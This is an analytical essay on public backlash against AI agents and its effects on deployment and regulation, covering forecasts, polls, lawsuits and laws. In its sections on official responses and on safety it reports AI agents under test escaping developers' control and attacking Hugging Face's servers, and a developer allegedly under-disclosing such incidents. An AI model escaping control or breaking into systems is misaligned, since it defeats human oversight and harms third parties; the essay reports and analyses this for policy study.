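Halving the base rate lowers the estimated probability of a backlash from 42 to 27 per cent. The base rate is also the hardest number to find, because nobody keeps the list of cases needed to calculate it. A forecaster who relied on cases that made the news might start with a base rate of 5 per cent and estimate the probability at 79 per cent.

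Multiplying the factors assumes that the features are independent, which they probably aren't. A union that opposes the agent will look for someone the agent has harmed, so the two features tend to occur together. If the factor for the union is only 1.5 once there is a victim, the estimate falls from 42 to 27 per cent, the same drop as from halving the base rate. With both changes, the estimate is 15 per cent.

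A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence twice. If the list contained only benefits lines run by city councils, nearly every agent on it would deal with callers who had not chosen it, under a contract the council could cancel. The base rate would already reflect those features, so the forecaster should not adjust for them again.

A forecast made on the day the service opens can't take into account whether there will be a victim. Without that information, the estimated chance of a backlash is 15 per cent. It rises to 42 per cent if a victim appears, and would fall to 4 per cent if the forecaster could be sure that none would.

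### What to watch in 2027

Forecasters can prepare for new evidence by deciding in advance what would change their minds. The thresholds below are judgements.

| Observation | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Americans who name AI or technology as the top problem (Gallup) | 5 per cent or more for several months | Still about 1 per cent at the end of the year |
| Workers worried that technology will make their jobs obsolete (Gallup, 27 per cent) | 35 per cent or more | Back to about 20 per cent |
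| People harmed by an agent they did not choose | A union or campaign group takes up a victim's case | The operator pays up and coverage ends within days |
| Decisions about specific agents | Several councils vote on phone agents or robotaxis | Proposals fail for lack of sponsors |
| Support for robotaxis in newly opened cities | Strong opposition grows after a year of service | Support climbs, as in San Francisco |
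| Ways to undo an agent's mistakes | Disputes pile up with nobody responsible | Card companies and states set clear rules |

The rows on victims and council decisions deserve the most weight because they track action. The last row is the easiest to overlook. The *State of AI Report* forecasts that in the coming year Visa or Mastercard will decide who pays when an agent makes a disputed purchase, and that a US state will require businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' agents. Either change would give angry people an alternative to protest, and the second would put agents to work for people who now mostly encounter them when others use them.

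A disaster would change the estimate fastest, but one may not happen soon. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens at all, they saw a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031. Together these figures imply roughly a 15 per cent chance by 2031, or about 3 per cent a year.

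## What opposition does to deployment and to safety rules

People who oppose AI can hold it back by not buying it, persuading officials to refuse permits, denying it land and electricity, suing, driving away its staff and investors, or getting a law passed. Opponents have tried all six, and so far denying land, blocking permits and suing have held it back far more than the rest.

### Land, permits, courts and customers

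Fights over land and electricity have had the largest measurable effect. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local resistance, counted $98 billion of American data-centre projects stalled amid opposition between late March and June 2025. Opponents blocked about a quarter of that and delayed the rest. The effect on AI agents is indirect, because an agent that can't run in one data centre will run in another, though perhaps at a higher price.

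Permits cover fewer products but work much faster. One California department took Cruise's driverless cars off the road in a day, and New York City has no robotaxi service. But most software agents need no permit, so officials can't block them by refusing one.

Lawsuits have changed particular products. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with them in November 2025, after parents sued over teenagers' suicides. Authors whose books Anthropic had taken from pirate libraries won a $1.5 billion settlement that year, although the judge had ruled that training AI on books was fair use. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, counts 142 American copyright suits over AI training and says the US government has sided with the industry in one of them. Butterick represents the plaintiffs in eight. People who sue have a legal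 claim of their own, so the number of suits is a poor measure of wider public feeling.

Boycotts have moved customers from one AI company to another. In late February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply the US military, just after the government fell out with Anthropic, which wanted guarantees against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Sensor Tower, an app analytics firm, estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often the next day, and Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the country. The boycott may have taught AI companies to be careful about military contracts. It did not reduce the use of AI, since Edelman's measure of near-daily use more than doubled between March and August.

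Staff and investors have been the least responsive to public disapproval. On 26 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The same day, Anthropic was pitching one of the largest share offerings in history to investors. Anthropic had warned in its filing for the offering that it would probably keep getting more than its share of government scrutiny, so investors could read about the political risk before deciding whether to buy.

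### How a visible harm becomes a law

A new law could bind every company at once, but legislators usually need a push to pass one. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls this push a focusing event. In *After Disaster* (1997), which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, he defines it as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests greater harm to come, and whose harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and officials must also learn of it at about the same time, so officials and industry have no chance to settle the matter quietly.

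The wreck of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* off Alaska in March 1989 is the standard example. Congress had failed for about 14 years to agree on who should pay for oil spills. After the wreck, television showed dead seabirds and blackened beaches, and environmental groups that had been losing the argument suddenly had a large audience. The spill broke the deadlock over existing proposals, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

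Legislators tend to use bills that are already drafted, so the law may not match the harm. In the early 1960s thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, were born with deformities after their mothers took the sedative thalidomide. An American regulator, Frances Kelsey, had kept the drug off the US market. The bill in Congress at the time came from Senator Estes Kefauver's inquiry into high drug prices. Congress dropped the main price measures, tightened safety rules and required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so proof of effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. The requirement has lasted more than 60 years, and few people would give it up.

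The Hugging Face break-in meets most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event, but it harmed one company's servers rather than a town or a recognisable group of people. An agent that wrongly cut off benefits for everyone in one county would alarm security experts much less, but would probably be a stronger focusing event.

Demand for further regulation tends to ease once a law exists. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Christopher Wlezien compared years of American surveys with government budgets. His model is R = P* − P, where R is people's demand for more of a policy, P* is the amount they want, and P is the amount they have. After Congress raised the defence budget, for example, fewer people said the government was spending too little on defence.

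The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose the strictness of AI law runs from 0 to 10 and is now 2. Anyone who wants a 3 or higher will tell a pollster that the government has done too little. If a new law raises strictness to 4, the people who wanted a 3 or a 4 will stop giving that answer, though nobody has changed their mind about AI. A fairly weak law could therefore relieve much of the pressure for a stronger one. However, Wlezien studied spending, not regulation, and the effect depends on people noticing the change. They may not notice a law about safety paperwork.

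### What Americans ask of government

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a poll of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 that used the same three answer options as Wlezien's surveys. In the poll, 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 per cent about the right amount and 8 per cent too much. Majorities of Democrats (77 per cent), independents (72) and Republicans (53) said too little, as did 43 per cent of the small group who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive. Some people who want more regulation are therefore optimistic about AI.

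Other polls give a rough idea of what people want that regulation to do. A CBS News poll in September found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In an AP-NORC poll in October, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, President Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown. In Rutgers' survey, 59 per cent wanted strict regulation and 25 per cent minimal regulation.

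The Future of Life Institute (2025) found stronger demands. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. The institute campaigns for a pause, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. But its result is compatible with the CBS finding, because respondents can see a conditional pause as a way of slowing down.

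People agree less about who should be in charge of AI than about whether it needs more regulation. The Future of Life Institute's respondents favoured international scientific bodies, national regulators and independent scientists over the companies. Fox News found voters divided. Men and people over 65 preferred that Congress take control, while women and younger voters preferred that the industry monitor itself. A legislator can therefore truthfully cite a large majority for "more regulation" while backing a rule that few of those people had in mind.

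Public opinion is clearest on disclosure. In the Rutgers survey, 76 per cent wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and fewer than 6 per cent disagreed.

### Rules about meeting an agent

Some laws already cover encounters between people and bots. California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive a Californian online about what it is in order to sell something or influence a vote. Bots that clearly identify themselves are allowed. The law would not have covered most of the encounters that angered people. Google's Duplex spoke to people by telephone rather than online, and AI Village's thank-you notes sold nothing and were identified as coming from an AI.

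The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since 2 August 2026, companies that supply AI systems meant to interact directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule applies even if the contact isn't commercial and nobody intends to deceive. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the rule doesn't require anyone to ask people first, so someone who gets forty emails a week from other people's agents has no grounds for complaint under it if the emails disclose that they come from AI.

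American telephone law comes closest to requiring consent. A 1991 statute bars most calls to homes and mobile phones that use an artificial voice, unless the person has agreed to receive them. In February 2024, weeks after a fake Joe Biden voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in a primary, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. But the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial courts need not follow the commission's reading of the statute, so they could reject this ruling. Email is less protected, because a 2003 federal law lets companies send advertising to strangers until they opt out.

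A right to reach a person is newer. Spain passed a customer service law in December 2025 that requires large companies and providers of essential services, such as water and electricity, to put customers through to a human on request. A European directive on financial services sold at a distance gives a similar right to customers using a chatbot or another online tool, mainly before they sign a contract. In the United States, two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. It would require businesses to disclose the use of AI in customer service and, on request, transfer callers to a person in the United States.

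| Rule | What it gives the person | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California bot disclosure law | No deception by bots about sales or votes online | In force since July 2019 |
| US ruling on AI voices in calls | Consent before most automated calls | In force since February 2024, though courts may differ |
| EU AI Act, transparency duties | Knowledge that they are dealing with AI | In force since August 2026 |
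| EU directive on distance financial services | A human on request, mainly before signing | Applies from June 2026 |
| Spanish customer service law | A human on request | Companies have until late December 2026 to comply |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Disclosure and a human on request | Bill, which lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it |

Disclosure rules are popular with legislators because they cost the state little and forbid nothing. They will still matter to companies that sell by phone, since the lender Luo studied lost sales when its chatbot identified itself. Disclosure seems to do little to prevent anger. Rob Pike was furious about the email he received even though it came with a disclosure. A right to reach a person does more for people who can't take their business elsewhere, such as callers to a benefits office or a water company, but only if somebody answers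 within a reasonable time.

### The official response to the incidents of 2026

California responded most forcefully to the incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit relies on two general state laws that long predate AI agents. One prohibits unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

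California states in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, while it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards the company had published since July (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

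The fines may be small, depending on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would come to $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each. The total could reach billions if the court instead counted every Californian misled by OpenAI's safety promises. The court orders the state is seeking probably matter more, because they would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

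Other states have sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT told its users. Florida sued first, in June, over alleged deceptive practices, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Its complaint asks the court to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. At least eight more states followed in October. Florida's attorney general is a Republican and California's is a Democrat, and neither risks much politically by suing an AI company.

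The federal government has demanded information but has not yet written rules. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The agency can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them, a power that applies more clearly to false safety claims than to an accident inside a laboratory. Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

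Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by four officials, which told companies to report incidents at once. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force commissioned a study of AI risks at its first official meeting on 15 October and discussed no new laws or rules. The 120-day period ends on 12 February 2027. The force builds on an accord that AI executives signed in September. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but a moral obligation alone doesn't let the government penalize a company that breaks it.

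Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Congress can hold hearings without the president, so they are close to certain in 2027. A strong federal law is much less certain, because overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. In the AP-NORC poll, two-thirds of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, so a veto might hurt his party politically.

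### Does opposition make AI safer?

Many people who worry about advanced AI welcome public opposition, including opposition that starts with unwanted phone calls or water use. They assume that opposition produces rules, that the rules address the serious hazards, that they bind the developers of the strongest models, and that they last. Serious hazards are those that could kill large numbers of people or cause irreversible harm, such as an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon or that escapes its developers' control. All four assumptions must be true for the argument to hold, so someone who gives each one a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument only a 24 per cent chance (0.7⁴).

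There is fairly good evidence that opposition produces rules, at least locally. Towns have restricted data centres, and city councils have tried to restrict robotaxis. Public wariness has also protected US states' power to regulate AI. In July 2025, after governors and attorneys general of both parties objected, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. National governments have been slower. In September 2026, Parekh (2026) in *AI* still described their response to the incidents as mostly debating, drafting and waiting.

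Few voters put AI among their main concerns, so politicians may be able to ignore the issue safely. Legislators do pass many laws on subjects that few voters think about, as long as most voters lean one way, but they are less likely to do so when a wealthy industry is lobbying against the bill.

It is harder to show that such rules address the serious hazards. People mostly oppose what they can see, so a town votes on a data centre's water supply and a legislature gives callers the right to speak to a human, but neither measure would stop an agent from breaking out of a test. Specialists have done more than public opposition to shape the rules that come closest to addressing those hazards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state,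 generally within 15 days. It grew out of an expert panel that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024.

Supporters of the argument have two replies. One is that slowing the construction of data centres slows the training of dangerous models, whatever the neighbours' reasons for objecting. This holds only if developers can't build elsewhere, and much of the blocked construction has been delayed rather than cancelled. The better reply is that public anger gives specialists' proposals a chance they would not otherwise have, as anger over the *Exxon Valdez* spill did for oil-spill law. On that view, voters don't need to understand how a model could escape its controls, as long as they are angry enough for a legislator to take up an existing draft and the draft is good.

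Another problem with the premise that rules bind the strongest developers is that people can't react to models they never encounter. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. Such models would not phone strangers or block junctions, so people who judge AI by their own encounters might grow calmer while the most dangerous systems kept working inside the companies. Opposition could make this worse by making models harder to release without making them harder to build. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

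The Hugging Face attack illustrates the problem. It came from models under test, and the public learned of it only when the companies disclosed it. If California's figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of its incidents.

The objection is strong but not decisive, because officials can examine what the public can't. California's lawsuit is about testing, not a product on sale. The state's transparency act also requires the largest developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. So rules can cover models the public doesn't see if legislators think to include them, though the public's encounters with AI give them no particular reason to. A lawsuit in San Francisco or an act of Congress does little about developers in China, where opinion of AI has been improving.

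Whether the rules last depends partly on their design. Wlezien's thermostat model suggests that the public will lose interest soon after a law passes, which is when companies start asking for exemptions. In May 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, then postponed its start from February to June 2026. The drug laws lasted longer because they gave a permanent agency the power to keep a product off the market. Support from both parties also helps, and AI regulation has that for now. In the Rutgers survey, 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation, even though the party with more trust in AI had changed.

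On this evidence, opposition is quite likely to produce rules, but less likely to produce rules that cover the most capable models. Opposition would improve safety most by forcing companies to disclose what happens internally, because voters, courts and legislators depend on that information for later decisions.

### The case that backlash leads to bad rules

Opponents of this argument think backlash makes policy worse without making it safer. They argue that legislators in a hurry regulate whatever caused the outcry, and that the public seldom sees the harm done by going without a technology. When American utilities cancelled reactors and burned coal instead, the smoke killed people, but nobody could identify who they were. A city that keeps out robotaxis may likewise have more road deaths than it would have with them, without anyone holding a hearing about the extra deaths.

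Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give resistance to self-driving cars and bans on legal advice from AI as examples of this mistake. They think advanced AI will transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by the abilities of the models. Narayanan and Kapoor first set out much of this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

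From that position, Kapoor and colleagues criticise two groups. The first expects superintelligence to sweep existing institutions aside, and includes critics of the industry who think the main way to stay safe is to slow the models down. The second treats existing professions and procedures as fixed and tries to make the technology fit around them. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to people who make the status quo a goal in itself.

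Kapoor and colleagues want institutional reform instead. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but a new drug still needs clinical trials that take years. One side assumes that this delay will vanish and the other accepts it, while Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe. They reason similarly about AI risk, treating alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, as only one of several defences. The most neglected is resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For agents, that could mean banks that can reverse a mistaken payment or hospitals that can keep working through a cyberattack.

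The criticism from Kapoor and colleagues fits some opponents of AI agents better than others. A drivers' union that wants a paid monitor in every robotaxi is defending its members' jobs. A benefits claimant who wants to reach a person after an agent has made a mistake is asking for a way to appeal, a kind of reform that Kapoor and colleagues should welcome. Their examples also leave out the losses that make people resist. A robotaxi can be safer than a human driver and still put that driver out of work.

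Institutions also rarely reform themselves without pressure. Congress argued over oil spills for 14 years before anything forced it to decide, and card companies may leave disputes over agents' purchases unresolved until enough customers complain. The public anger that produces bad rules may also be necessary for reform. Which one results depends on whether someone has worked out in advance who pays for an agent's mistake, who must report an accident, and how a person who never chose the agent can get a wrong decision reversed.
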